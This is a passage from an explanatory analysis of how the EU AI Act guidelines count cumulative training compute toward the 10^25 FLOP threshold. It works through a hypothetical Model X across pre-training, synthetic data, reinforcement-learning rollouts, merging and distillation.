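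The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which take up a lot of memory. Developers often discard them and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them adds another forward pass, which increases the work by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a formula with a factor of 8 for estimating training time with the software Megatron-LM. For Model X, full recomputation would raise the work done by the chips to 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out, so the pre-training figure stays at 8.4 × 10^24. This makes sense because repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't make the model more capable. To leave it out, a provider that reads operation counts directly from its chips has to subtract it, whereas model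 FLOP utilisation already excludes it.

Providers could make the largest error with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In the April draft, the AI Office defined P as the parameters "active per forward pass". The final guidelines define it as the total number of parameters but restrict the short formula to dense models, so mixture-of-experts models have no short formula. The general rule of multiplying passes by operations still applies to them. Under that rule, providers would count only the active parameters, because the computer performs no operations with the others. Erben and colleagues, *UberWeb* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* all use active parameters.

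DeepSeek-V3's figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, counts only the parameters active for each token. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

Some Nvidia chips can also skip parameters that are zero, if the zeros follow a set pattern, and Nvidia advertises a peak speed for this that is twice the ordinary one. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters and adjust H to match. The final guidelines don't mention this kind of sparsity. Their examples use the ordinary peaks, which are correct unless the training run skipped zeros.

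### When the methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods using 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database, covering models whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. A provider with complete records of its own training should be able to do better, because these estimates rely on what developers chose to publish.

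The experts therefore proposed a rule, R2, under which providers would report both estimates and regulators would compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The geometric mean is suitable because it treats an estimate of double the true value and an estimate of half the true value as equally wrong. The study's annex specifies the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake, but the two means differ by less than 2% when one estimate is 1.4 times the other.

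Near the threshold, the choice of average can determine which side a model falls on. Suppose the hardware-based estimate for Model X's pre-training was 1.4 times the architecture-based one, or 1.18 × 10^25. The geometric mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, while the ordinary average would be 1.01 × 10^25, just over it. Averaging can also make a good estimate worse. If the provider has exact token counts but had to guess its utilisation, the architecture-based figure is better on its own. R2's requirement to report both figures is more useful than the averaging, because a regulator who sees a large gap knows where to look for a mistake.

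The Commission didn't adopt R2. A provider may use one method, or different methods for different items, "as appropriate to what is being estimated". This flexibility is useful because each method has limits. GPU records include everything that ran on the chips, even evaluations and other work that need not count, and they can't cover computation on another company's hardware. The architecture-based method can treat each item separately, but only if the provider knows the item's details.

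### What the 30% margin allows

The margin applies to the reported estimate, so an estimate of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 5.9 × 10^24 to 1.09 × 10^25. The upper end of that range is above the threshold. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. Two providers with identical training runs of 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP could report 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25, and both would be within the margin.

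The April draft set a narrower margin, presuming approximations to be valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission says it widened the margin because precise estimates are difficult to make, for example before training is complete.

The threshold remains 10^25, not 1.3 × 10^25, because Article 51(2) refers to the computation actually used and the Commission's margin concerns only how accurately a provider has to estimate it. The guidelines don't specify what a provider should do when its best estimate is below 10^25 but the range extends above it. However, they require the provider's "best judgement", so a provider that believes its total is 1.1 × 10^25 can't report 8.5 × 10^24 merely because the margin would cover the difference.

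Once a dense model has finished pre-training, its provider knows P and D almost exactly, and the formula's main remaining error is usually that it omits the few percent of compute used for attention. Adding 6% to Model X's pre-training figure gives 8.9 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. A margin as wide as 30% is more useful for forecasts and for computation that the provider can't observe, such as generating text with another company's model of unknown size.

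## When does generating synthetic data count?

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced, such as textbook chapters, worked solutions to maths problems or rewritten web pages. Under Annex A.1 of the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to generate it counts toward a model's cumulative training compute if that model trains on the data and the data is not publicly accessible. The provider has to include all the forward passes that generated the data, even those for samples it later threw away.

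In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and selects the top 10 for training. The compute for all 100 counts because it "was necessary to create the selected 10". Generating the other 90 wasn't literally necessary to create those 10, but the developer needed a larger set to find the best ones, and the quality of the training data comes partly from that selection. The discarded samples therefore contributed to the model's capabilities, which is the Commission's general test for what counts.

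### What Model X's synthetic data adds

Suppose the developer of Model X used an in-house model, also with 200 billion parameters, to generate 1 trillion tokens. The developer kept 250 billion of them, which are part of the 7 trillion tokens used to pre-train Model X. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating all 1 trillion tokens took 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's rule counts all of it, not just the 10^23 FLOP used to generate the tokens the developer kept, so Model X's running total rises from 8.4 × 10^24 to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

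Training on the kept tokens took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than generating the data took and is already included in the pre-training figure. If the generator and the trained model are the same size and the developer keeps a share k of the samples, generation takes 1/(3k) times as much compute as one training pass over the kept data. That is about 3.3 times as much in the Commission's example, where k is 10%, and about 33 times as much if the developer keeps only the best 1% of samples.

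The figure for Model X assumes short prompts. The forward passes a generator runs on its input also count, because they are part of producing the data. If the in-house model had rewritten web pages about as long as its own output, it would have processed another trillion tokens, and the entry would double to 8 × 10^23. The compute used to generate reasoning before a final answer also counts, even if the developer deletes the reasoning before training.

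Choosing the samples can also take compute. Having a 20-billion-parameter model read and score the full trillion tokens would take another 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The synthetic-data rule covers only the passes that generate data, so the general rule applies to the scoring. Under that rule, the scoring appears to count, as does other filtering with AI models.

### The exemption for published data

The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data".

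The reason holds for text that a provider collects from the web. Language models wrote some of those pages, but the pages are seldom labeled, and the provider can't know which model wrote them or how many drafts came first. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that datasets in general are hard to audit for synthetic text, and that tracing such text to a particular model is even harder.

The reason is much weaker when a provider publishes data it generated itself, because it has the records. The exemption still applies, since the Commission doesn't limit it to other people's data. The developer of Model X could put its 250 billion tokens online and subtract 4 × 10^23 FLOP from the total. The compute used to generate the 750 billion discarded tokens probably wouldn't count either, even if those tokens stayed private, because the counting rule applies only to data the model trains on.

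This makes no difference for Model X. But if its developer had generated 5 trillion tokens, the entry would be 2 × 10^24 and the total 1.04 × 10^25. Publishing the data would then bring the total back under the threshold. It would also give competitors the data, which should discourage most companies from publishing their best material. The Commission doesn't define "publicly accessible", so it is unclear whether a dataset qualifies if people have to register or pay for it. It also doesn't address data that a provider publishes only after training, when the model may already have crossed the threshold.

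The Commission's stated reason would also justify a wider exemption than it allows. Synthetic text in a private dataset from a data broker can be just as hard to tell apart from human writing, yet it gets no exemption. A better argument, which the Commission doesn't make, is that every developer can train on published data, so the compute used to generate it does little to set one model apart from the others.

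### Discarded samples and failed experiments

The annex also excludes "experiments in synthetic data generation that fail and whose results are discarded". Such an experiment gives the developer's staff lessons but no training data, so its compute doesn't count toward the total. A successful generation run does supply training data, even if the developer throws away a great deal of the text it produces.

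This creates a sharp jump in the total. If the developer of Model X kept 1% of its trillion tokens, the full 4 × 10^23 FLOP would count, but none of it would count if the developer kept no tokens. A provider with a poor batch of data and a total just over the threshold might therefore be better off discarding the whole batch.

It is hardest to tell what counts when a developer tries several methods at once. Suppose it generates ten batches of 100 billion tokens, each with a different set of instructions, and trains on the best batch. It could describe the other nine as failed experiments, and then only 4 × 10^22 FLOP would count. A regulator could reply that this is the same as generating ten samples and selecting one, except that the samples are larger, so the full 4 × 10^23 FLOP should count. The guidelines don't specify which description is right.

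The best guide seems to be how the developer made the choice. If people studied the batches, concluded that one set of instructions worked and then used it to generate new data, the nine other batches contributed only knowledge about which instructions to use. If software scored all the text and passed the highest-scoring batch straight into training, the case looks much more like the Commission's 100 samples. The exemption would also be hard to claim if an AI system ran the trials and adjusted the instructions by itself, because no human would have learnt which instructions worked.

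A developer may test a method in a pilot run of 10 billion tokens, find that it works and repeat it on a larger scale. If the pilot's tokens go into the training set, the compute used to generate them counts. If the developer discards them, that compute should still be exempt even though the pilot succeeded, because the exemption covers compute that helps through human learning, and failed experiments are only one example.

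### Data from other companies' models

The Commission makes no exception for synthetic data that someone else generated. A provider that buys a private synthetic dataset, or pays to generate data with another company's model, has to count the compute used to generate that data, even though it could not observe that compute directly.

In the April 2025 draft of the guidelines, the European Commission's AI Office acknowledged that a provider may be unable to calculate the compute used to generate synthetic data it gets from a supplier, and may not know how many samples the supplier rejected. The draft allowed "reasonable estimates" where precise information was impractical to obtain, as long as the provider documented its method. The Commission left this passage out of the final guidelines, but their 30% margin and the duty to document assumptions serve much the same purpose.

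A provider that generates text through another company's model usually knows how many tokens it paid for and how many it discarded, but not the model's size. If Model X's trillion tokens had come from such a model, the provider could work backwards from the threshold. Its pre-training figure is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, and generating a trillion tokens would use up that margin only if the other model had about 800 billion active parameters per token. Mistakes below that level matter little. Assuming 100 billion active parameters when the true number is 300 billion would understate the total by 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or less than 5%.

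Compute is harder to estimate for bought datasets, because the buyer sees only the samples the supplier kept. The table shows what Model X's total compute would be if its 250 billion synthetic tokens had come from a supplier with a 200-billion-parameter model.

| Share of samples the supplier kept | Tokens generated | Generation compute (FLOP) | Model X's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 billion | 1 × 10^23 | 8.5 × 10^24 |
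| 25% | 1 trillion | 4 × 10^23 | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 2.5 trillion | 1 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| 5% | 5 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 1% | 25 trillion | 1 × 10^25 | 1.84 × 10^25 |

The same dataset could therefore leave Model X well below the threshold or far above it. That uncertainty is too large for a 30% margin to cover, so a provider close to the threshold would be wise to ask for the supplier's rejection rate before buying the data.

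The guidelines don't mention chat logs, and it is unclear whether the compute behind them counts. Many companies train new models on users' conversations with an earlier chatbot. Read literally, the rule covers the forward passes that generated the chatbot's answers, but the company ran them to serve its customers and would have done so without training a new model. The template for the public summary of training content, which every provider has to publish, offers some support for leaving this compute out. It treats user data and synthetic data as separate sources, according to the European Commission's FAQ, and datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes the synthetic category as data created by or for the provider with other AI models. This is weak evidence, though, because the template serves a different duty.

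### Should reusable data count at all?

Erben and colleagues would not count most of the compute used to generate synthetic data. Their main argument is that a developer can store synthetic data, use it years later and train entirely different models on it, just as with human-written data. They therefore see generation as a way of making a dataset rather than as part of training. Their rule R1 would still count the compute used to generate data tied to the model's current state, such as many of the rollouts in reinforcement learning.

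The experts also doubt that anyone can measure the compute consistently. One developer might generate 10 answers and keep the best, while another generates 100 to get one of similar quality, so similar training examples can take very different amounts of compute to produce. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers hadn't disclosed their compute. Finally, the experts argue that the rules shouldn't treat a company that generates data in-house differently from one that buys it.

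The measurement problem applies only to bought data, because a provider can log every token it generates itself. The Commission also meets the demand for equal treatment, at least on paper, by counting both kinds of data, whereas the experts would count neither. But a buyer who knows nothing about rejected samples may well report less compute than a company that generated the same data itself.

A stronger objection is that two models trained on equally good text should be equally capable, whether people or machines wrote it, but only the machine-written text adds its generation compute to the total. Reuse moves the total even further from the compute actually used. If a developer trains three models on the same trillion synthetic tokens, each model's total appears to include the full 4 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate them, because the Commission provides no way to divide it between the models.

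On the other hand, leaving synthetic data out would let a developer move compute from training into data generation and report a smaller total for an equally capable model. Erben and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic maths problems raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a standard test of school-level maths, from 45% to 68%. The additional compute was about 2% of that used in the original training. The result supports counting synthetic data as a source of capability, but it also shows the limits of doing so in FLOP, since an extra 2% would hardly change a model's total.

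The legal argument favours the Commission, as Erben and colleagues concede. If the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data never counted toward the cumulative total, recital 111's mention of "synthetic data generation" would cover very little.

Erben and colleagues distinguish the compute used to train the generator, to generate the data, and to train the new model on that data. The Commission's rule for synthetic data mentions only the forward passes, so the generator's own training appears not to count, as with the training of teacher models in distillation.

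### How much synthetic data models use

Published figures are incomplete, but they show that developers now generate trillions of tokens of synthetic text. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had pre-trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, including trillions written by earlier Qwen models. Nemotron-CC, a public web dataset that Nvidia described in December 2024, contains about 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. Because the dataset is public, any provider can train on it without counting the compute Nvidia used to create it.

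These amounts needn't add much to a total. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters per token, which puts its pre-training at about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating 5 trillion tokens for it with a 72-billion-parameter model would have added about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 15%. Alibaba hasn't published how many tokens it generated, how large the generating models were or what share of the tokens it discarded, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

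The developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish the synthetic share of their training data. The European Commission requires providers to list synthetic data among the sources in their mandatory public summaries, but its FAQ describes the size figures as broad ranges for each type of content, such as text or audio. A summary can therefore show that a model trained on synthetic text, but not how much there was or how much compute it took to generate.

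## How are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counted?

A provider's own fine-tuning counts toward cumulative training compute. Recital 111 lists it, and it updates the model's parameters, which is enough under Annex A.1 of the guidelines. Reinforcement learning also updates the parameters, but much of its compute can go into generating the model outputs used for training, and the annex has no explicit rule for that compute.

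### Fine-tuning by the provider

Fine-tuning takes the same 6 FLOP per parameter per token as pre-training but usually uses far fewer tokens. Fine-tuning a model the size of Model X on 10 billion tokens of sample conversations would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.1% of the threshold.

Developers often freeze most of a model's parameters and train only the rest, which saves only part of the compute. According to Erben and colleagues, a frozen parameter still takes four FLOP per token, because training uses it in the forward pass and in sending the error back through the model, and skips only the calculation of its own update. With 99% of the parameters frozen, the run in the example would still take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP. All of it counts, because the frozen parameters are used to compute the updates to the others.

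Until recently, a provider could have ignored fine-tuning with little effect on its total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate the compute for fine-tuning Llama 3 405B by assuming that each example has 1,000 tokens and so takes 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. Meta reported about 9,000 training steps, and the experts guessed from the batch size in pre-training that each step used 16,000 examples. That gives 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 for pre-training. Fine-tuning batches are often much smaller than pre-training batches, so the updates may have taken less than 1%.

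On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the compute used to write the examples. According to Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta had the model write 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best. Writing a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so writing 10 to 30 answers takes between 3 and 10 times as much as one training pass over the answer kept. If Meta had produced all its fine-tuning data this way, the share would rise from 1% to between 4% and 10%. Under the synthetic-data rule, the compute used to write the rejected answers counts too.

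In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office wrote that pre-training made up the "vast majority" of cumulative compute for the most advanced models, but the European Commission left that remark out of the final guidelines. Separate rules apply when another company fine-tunes a model. According to the Commission's FAQ, that company becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

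### What happens in a reinforcement-learning step

A typical step for a reasoning model begins with a batch of problems, such as maths questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. A rollout can be a single written solution or a long series of actions in which the model runs commands, reads the results and tries again.

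The developer may score the rollouts with a program that compares each final answer with the correct one, or with another AI model that judges their quality. The training software then runs forward and backward passes on some or all of the rollouts to update the parameters, and the updated model generates the next batch.

For reinforcement learning, Annex A.1 expressly includes the compute for passes that update the parameters, but the compute used to train auxiliary models "such as value functions or reward models" need not be counted. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and a value function predicts how well an unfinished rollout will turn out.

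It is unclear how this exemption applies to some designs in which the value function shares most of its parameters with the model it helps to train, so one backward pass trains both. The European Commission applies the exemption "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", but it also requires providers to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Because the shared parameters end up in the released model, a cautious provider would count the shared pass and leave out only the extra compute for the value function.

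A provider has to work out from the more general rules how to count the rest of the reinforcement learning step (generating rollouts, scoring them and using tools).

### Why rollouts probably count

The general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The compute used to generate rollouts clearly counts, because reinforcement learning can't update the model without rollouts to score.

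The synthetic-data rule leads to the same result, because rollouts are model-written text that providers use for training and rarely publish. The rule also covers discarded samples, which matters a great deal here because developers often discard all the attempts at a problem if every one succeeds or every one fails. Under many common training methods, the model learns nothing from comparing such attempts.

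The list of exemptions also supports this reading. Developers use value functions and reward models mainly in reinforcement learning, so the drafters must have had reinforcement learning in mind when they exempted the training of those models. They did not exempt rollouts, and no other entry on the list covers them, because rollouts are not purely diagnostic and they improve the model through parameter updates, not through lessons learnt by the developer's staff.

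The AI Office's draft named reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the final annex does not mention any form of reinforcement learning. This omission is only weak evidence that providers can leave reinforcement learning out of their count, because the annex is not meant as a complete list. A provider could still argue that the Commission would have mentioned such a large item if it had wanted providers to count it.

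If rollouts are synthetic data, the exemption for published data should apply to them too. But few providers would want to publish a reasoning model's rollouts, because they show in detail how the model solves problems.

### What AlphaGo Zero adds

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Erben and colleagues analysed, used about 540 times as much compute to produce each move in its practice games as to train on that move. Its neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure explored the positions that could follow and returned a better choice. The network then learned to predict that choice, which strengthened the next search.

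AlphaGo Zero ran about 1,600 simulations for every move, each with roughly one forward pass. A training pass takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, so the ratio of simulation compute to training compute is about 1,600 / 3, or 533.

A language model normally runs one forward pass for each token it writes, so its ratio is much lower. If a developer trains on all the rollouts once, writing them takes a third as much compute as the updates. The ratio rises when the developer discards rollouts, and it would rise much further if the model searched through many possible continuations before choosing one. Erben and colleagues would count this search toward the total when it forms part of training, but it doesn't count when a finished model uses it to answer a customer.

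The reason given for counting AlphaGo Zero's search is that its results would have been much less useful to a different model. This applies only partly to language models, because text from one model's reinforcement learning can evidently be useful to another. DeepSeek, for example, used its reasoning model R1 to help prepare about 800,000 samples and fine-tuned several smaller models on them, with good results.

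The experts' test also gives uneven results for text that a model writes for its own training. They include reinforcement-learning loops in which a model's outputs determine its next training data. But in their analysis of Tülu 405B, they leave out answers that the model wrote before its preference training, treating them as reusable data. If a developer has its model write a large batch of text, trains the model on it, and repeats this five times, it is unclear whether the text should count. The Commission's synthetic-data rule avoids this problem because unpublished text counts whether the model wrote it in one batch or in a continuous loop.

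### Scoring, reference copies and tools

When another AI model scores the rollouts, its forward passes affect what the trained model learns, so they appear to count under the general rule. The exemption for reward models covers training them and doesn't mention running them. Erben and colleagues likewise count the compute used to run frozen preference models whose output is specific to the model in training, but not the compute used to train those preference models.

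Scoring rollouts can add a lot of compute. A reward model with 20 billion parameters that read 4 trillion tokens of rollouts would use 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A judge with 200 billion parameters would use 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same tokens, as much as a model of that size uses to generate them. It would use more if it wrote out its reasoning before giving a score.

Many methods also compare the model with a frozen earlier copy of itself to keep it from changing too much. The copy processes the same text, which adds a forward pass. For Tülu's preference training, Erben and colleagues therefore count 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 6 for training and 2 for the copy's forward pass. They include the copy's passes because the results have no use outside that training run. The general rule also supports including them.

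Running code is harder to classify but rarely affects the total. The Act counts only operations that involve floating-point numbers, and most software tests work mainly with whole numbers and text. Even 100,000 processor cores, each performing 5 × 10^10 floating-point operations a second for 30 days, would add only 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A physics simulation on GPUs or a tool that is itself a large AI model could add more. Both would seem to count, because the model learns from their outputs.

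Tool outputs also add compute, because the model has to read each error message, web page or file, and reading a token takes the same forward pass as writing one. If an agent reads three tokens for every one it writes, a provider that counts only the written tokens will report a quarter of the true compute for its rollouts.

A provider that works from GPU-hours would overstate the total if it applied the pre-training utilisation rate to the whole cluster. Chips that generate text often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they can perform far fewer operations per hour than in pre-training. Counting tokens will usually be more accurate for this stage.

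### Model X's final total

The developer of Model X finishes with reinforcement learning. The model generates 4 trillion tokens of rollouts, which takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12), or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Simple programs check the answers using negligible compute. The developer selects 0.5 trillion of these tokens and trains on them without a reference copy, which takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Item | Basis for counting it | FLOP |
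|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Express rule on parameter updates | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data for pre-training | Express rule on unpublished synthetic data | 4 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | Express rule on parameter updates | 6 × 10^23 |
| *Subtotal without rollouts* | | *9.4 × 10^24* |
| Rollouts | Inferred from the general rule and the synthetic-data rule | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **1.1 × 10^25** |

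Model X therefore crosses the threshold only if the rollouts count, in which case the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Without them, the total is 6% below the threshold. The result doesn't depend on the exact number of rollouts, since 1.5 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold. It doesn't depend on the synthetic data either, since the total would still be 1.06 × 10^25 without it.

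Although the rollouts make up only 15% of the total, the provider can't use the 30% margin to leave them out. A provider that knowingly omits them is making a legal judgement about what counts, and would have to defend that judgement on legal grounds.

### How much compute now goes into reinforcement learning

Post-training's share of compute has grown since Llama 3, although the published figures are too different to form a consistent series. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. They say they probably would not have foreseen this shift a year earlier.

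The 20% comes from an outside estimate and is probably too high. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours to develop R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which is between 5% and 6% of the roughly 2.66 million used for V3's pre-training. The share of FLOP may be smaller still, because chips generate text inefficiently.

Later models used more compute after pre-training. xAI said in July 2025 that it had scaled up reinforcement learning for Grok 4 to the level of pre-training, which would make it about half of the total training compute, but it gave no FLOP figures. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish a breakdown, so the share for the strongest models of 2026 is uncertain.

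As post-training's share of compute grows, a smaller pre-training run is enough to bring a model over the threshold. If post-training takes 1% of the total, a model can use 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training before it reaches 10^25. At 20%, the limit is 8 × 10^24, and at 50% it is 5 × 10^24. How rollouts are counted makes no difference for Grok 4, which would be far above the threshold on its pre-training alone. It also made no difference for R1, because V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and reinforcement learning could have used twice the compute of pre-training without bringing the total to 10^25. It matters most for models with pre-training runs of roughly 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP.

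Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited insight into how developers train models to reason, and they ask for more technical details before anyone gives definitive guidance. The Commission may have left out an express rule on rollouts because it faced the same difficulty, though it doesn't say so.

### Training that continues after release

Many providers keep improving a model after releasing it. The European Commission expects them to count the compute this takes, but a provider might cite the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111 to argue that the count stops at release.

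That argument has little support in Article 51(2), which sets no end date. The recital describes what the total "includes", so it doesn't necessarily exclude later training. Stopping the count at release would also let a provider release a model just under the threshold and finish training it a week later.

Small updates can therefore add up. Suppose the developer had released Model X before any reinforcement learning, at 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and then issued an update every three months that used 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The third update, nine months after release, would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25. The Commission treats all the versions as one model, so the count doesn't restart with each update.

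Under its draft, the AI Office would instead have treated a provider's modification of its own model as a distinct model if the modification significantly changed the systemic risk. It would have presumed such a change when the modification used more than roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This would have affected which documents and risk assessments the provider had to prepare. The new model's compute total would still have included the training behind any parameters it reused, so the count would not have restarted from zero.

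The Commission's broad idea of a single model makes the compute total unclear when a provider develops several versions from one base model. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then spends another 6 × 10^23 on each of two versions, one for programming and one for conversation. Each version has benefited from 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but if both are part of the same model, all the training adds up to 1.02 × 10^25. The general rule supports separate totals, since training the programming version contributed nothing to the conversational one, while the lifecycle rule, read literally, supports the sum. The guidelines don't address this conflict.

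It is also unclear what to count when a model learns directly from its users. A coding assistant might suggest a line of code, record whether the programmer accepts it, and use the programmer's decision for reinforcement learning. The compute used for the updates counts. The forward passes that produced the suggestion are rollouts, but it is unclear whether they count because, as with old chat logs, the provider ran them to serve a customer. Extra suggestions that the provider generates only for training should count.

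Erben and colleagues expect that some providers may move to continuous training, in which a model keeps receiving updates and accumulating compute with no clear end point. The model will eventually cross any fixed threshold unless the provider starts again with a new model, even if each month's training adds very little to its capabilities.

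## What is counted when a model is built from other models?

Developers often average several copies of a model, start a new model from an old one's parameters, or train a small model on a large one's output. The compute used to train the earlier model counts mainly when that model's parameters end up in the new one. Under Annex A.1 of the guidelines, that compute is added to the new model's total. Training an earlier model that only supplied text or scores doesn't count.

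### Merged, averaged and reused weights

When models are merged, the European Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into the merger (Annex A.1). The same rule applies when a developer trains existing weights further. Almost all of a merged model's total comes from this earlier training, because merging itself takes little compute. The simplest way to merge two models of the same design is to average each parameter with its counterpart. For two models with 200 billion parameters each, this takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP, as much as Model X uses to generate one token.

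The annex doesn't explain how to count compute when the merged models share part of their training history. In the earlier example, a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has two specialised versions, each trained with another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the provider merges the two versions, adding up their full histories gives 1.92 × 10^25 FLOP, but that counts the base model's training twice. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and adding the specialised training, which gives 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's wording supports the same result, since the provider performed the base training only once.

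Many developers also average checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in one training run. Each checkpoint includes all the training of the one before it, so the total is the compute of the run, however many checkpoints the developer averages.

Merging models with no common base is more likely to push the total past the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce a merged model with a total of 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would also add the two figures, though they concede that the sum overstates the merged model's capabilities, which don't grow in proportion to compute. They worry that such a rule could discourage a useful technique.

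They propose a different method for what they call bootstrapped models, such as a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models. They would count only the component with the most training compute. If a developer combined ten models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, the total would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP under this proposal and 4 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule. Their argument is based on an analogy with ensembles, in which software sends each question to one of several separate models or picks the best answer. They would not add up the compute of an ensemble's members, because the ensemble draws on abilities its members already have.

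It is unclear why assembled models should get this treatment when merged models don't. Averaging combines several models into one set of parameters, while a mixture-of-experts model can keep them all, so it should retain more of the original training. Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule prevents this but overstates some totals. A provider with an overstated total can still try to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities.

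### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The annex calls the teacher the "parent model" and lets the provider leave out the compute used to train it. The exemption doesn't cover the compute used to run the teacher, so the synthetic-data rule still applies to any unpublished text the teacher generates.

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 20 billion parameters from scratch on 10 trillion unpublished tokens that Model X generated from short prompts. The developer discards none of the tokens.

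| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the student | 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating the text with Model X | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 4 × 10^24 |
| **Student's total** | | **5.2 × 10^24** |
| Training Model X | Left out | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| *Total if the teacher's training counted* | | *1.6 × 10^25* |

The exemption therefore keeps the student model at about half the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Generating the text accounts for more than three quarters of the student's total, which would have reached the threshold if the teacher had about 440 billion active parameters.

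The exemption departs from the Commission's general rule, because the teacher's training plainly contributes to what the student can do. The Commission gives no reason for the exemption, but there is a good practical case for it. If the teacher's training counted, every student of Model X would start at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even a model with one billion parameters trained on a few thousand answers. The total would be a poor guide to the student's capabilities.

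A company could train a very capable teacher model, keep it in-house and sell a student model that has much of its ability. The company might still have duties for the teacher. Recital 97, which the European Commission's AI Office quoted in its April 2025 draft, says that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In Section 3.1.2 of the final guidelines, the Commission also treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. It remains unclear whether generating training data for a commercial model is such a process.

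Some teachers read existing text instead of writing new text. They give a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match these "soft labels". Reading 10 trillion tokens would take Model X the same 4 × 10^24 FLOP as writing them. The guidelines don't mention soft labels, but the general rule suggests that this compute counts.

Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's soft labels but not its written text, which they regard as reusable data. The student's total would then be 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP with soft labels and 1.2 × 10^24 with text. This distinction looks weak, because a developer can also store soft labels and reuse them for any student that uses the same tokenizer. It makes more sense when the student writes the text and the teacher grades it, because that material depends on what the student can do at the time.

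Two of the annex's rules conflict when a developer makes a student model by deleting most of a teacher model's parameters and retraining the rest on the teacher's output. The rule on reused weights includes the teacher's training compute, while the distillation exemption excludes it. Counting it is safer, because the student's parameters are a product of that training.

### Is an in-house student a new model?

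So far the example has treated the student as a separate model. In Section 2.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission notes that distillation, merging and similar techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore uses the broad notion of a model described earlier, under which anything the provider develops "downstream" of the large pre-training run belongs to the same model.

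A student model trained on Model X's output is, in an obvious sense, downstream of Model X's pre-training. If that makes the student part of the same model, its own compute total hardly matters, because Model X is already presumed to be a systemic-risk model and the safety duties, which cover the whole lifecycle, would extend to the student. The distillation exemption would then do little for in-house students and would mainly help companies that train students on another company's model.

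Lawyers' summaries of Section 2.2 lean toward this broad reading, although they don't address the conflict. In its comparison of the draft and final guidelines, Orrick writes that a provider's later development is "never a new model" and gives fine-tuning as an example. It doesn't discuss distillation or mention the exemption for teachers in its summary of the annex. The testing company DEKRA lists distillation among the ways to modify an existing model in *General purpose AI models and EU AI Act*. But that list is loose, because it also includes retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model documents to consult and need not change its parameters.

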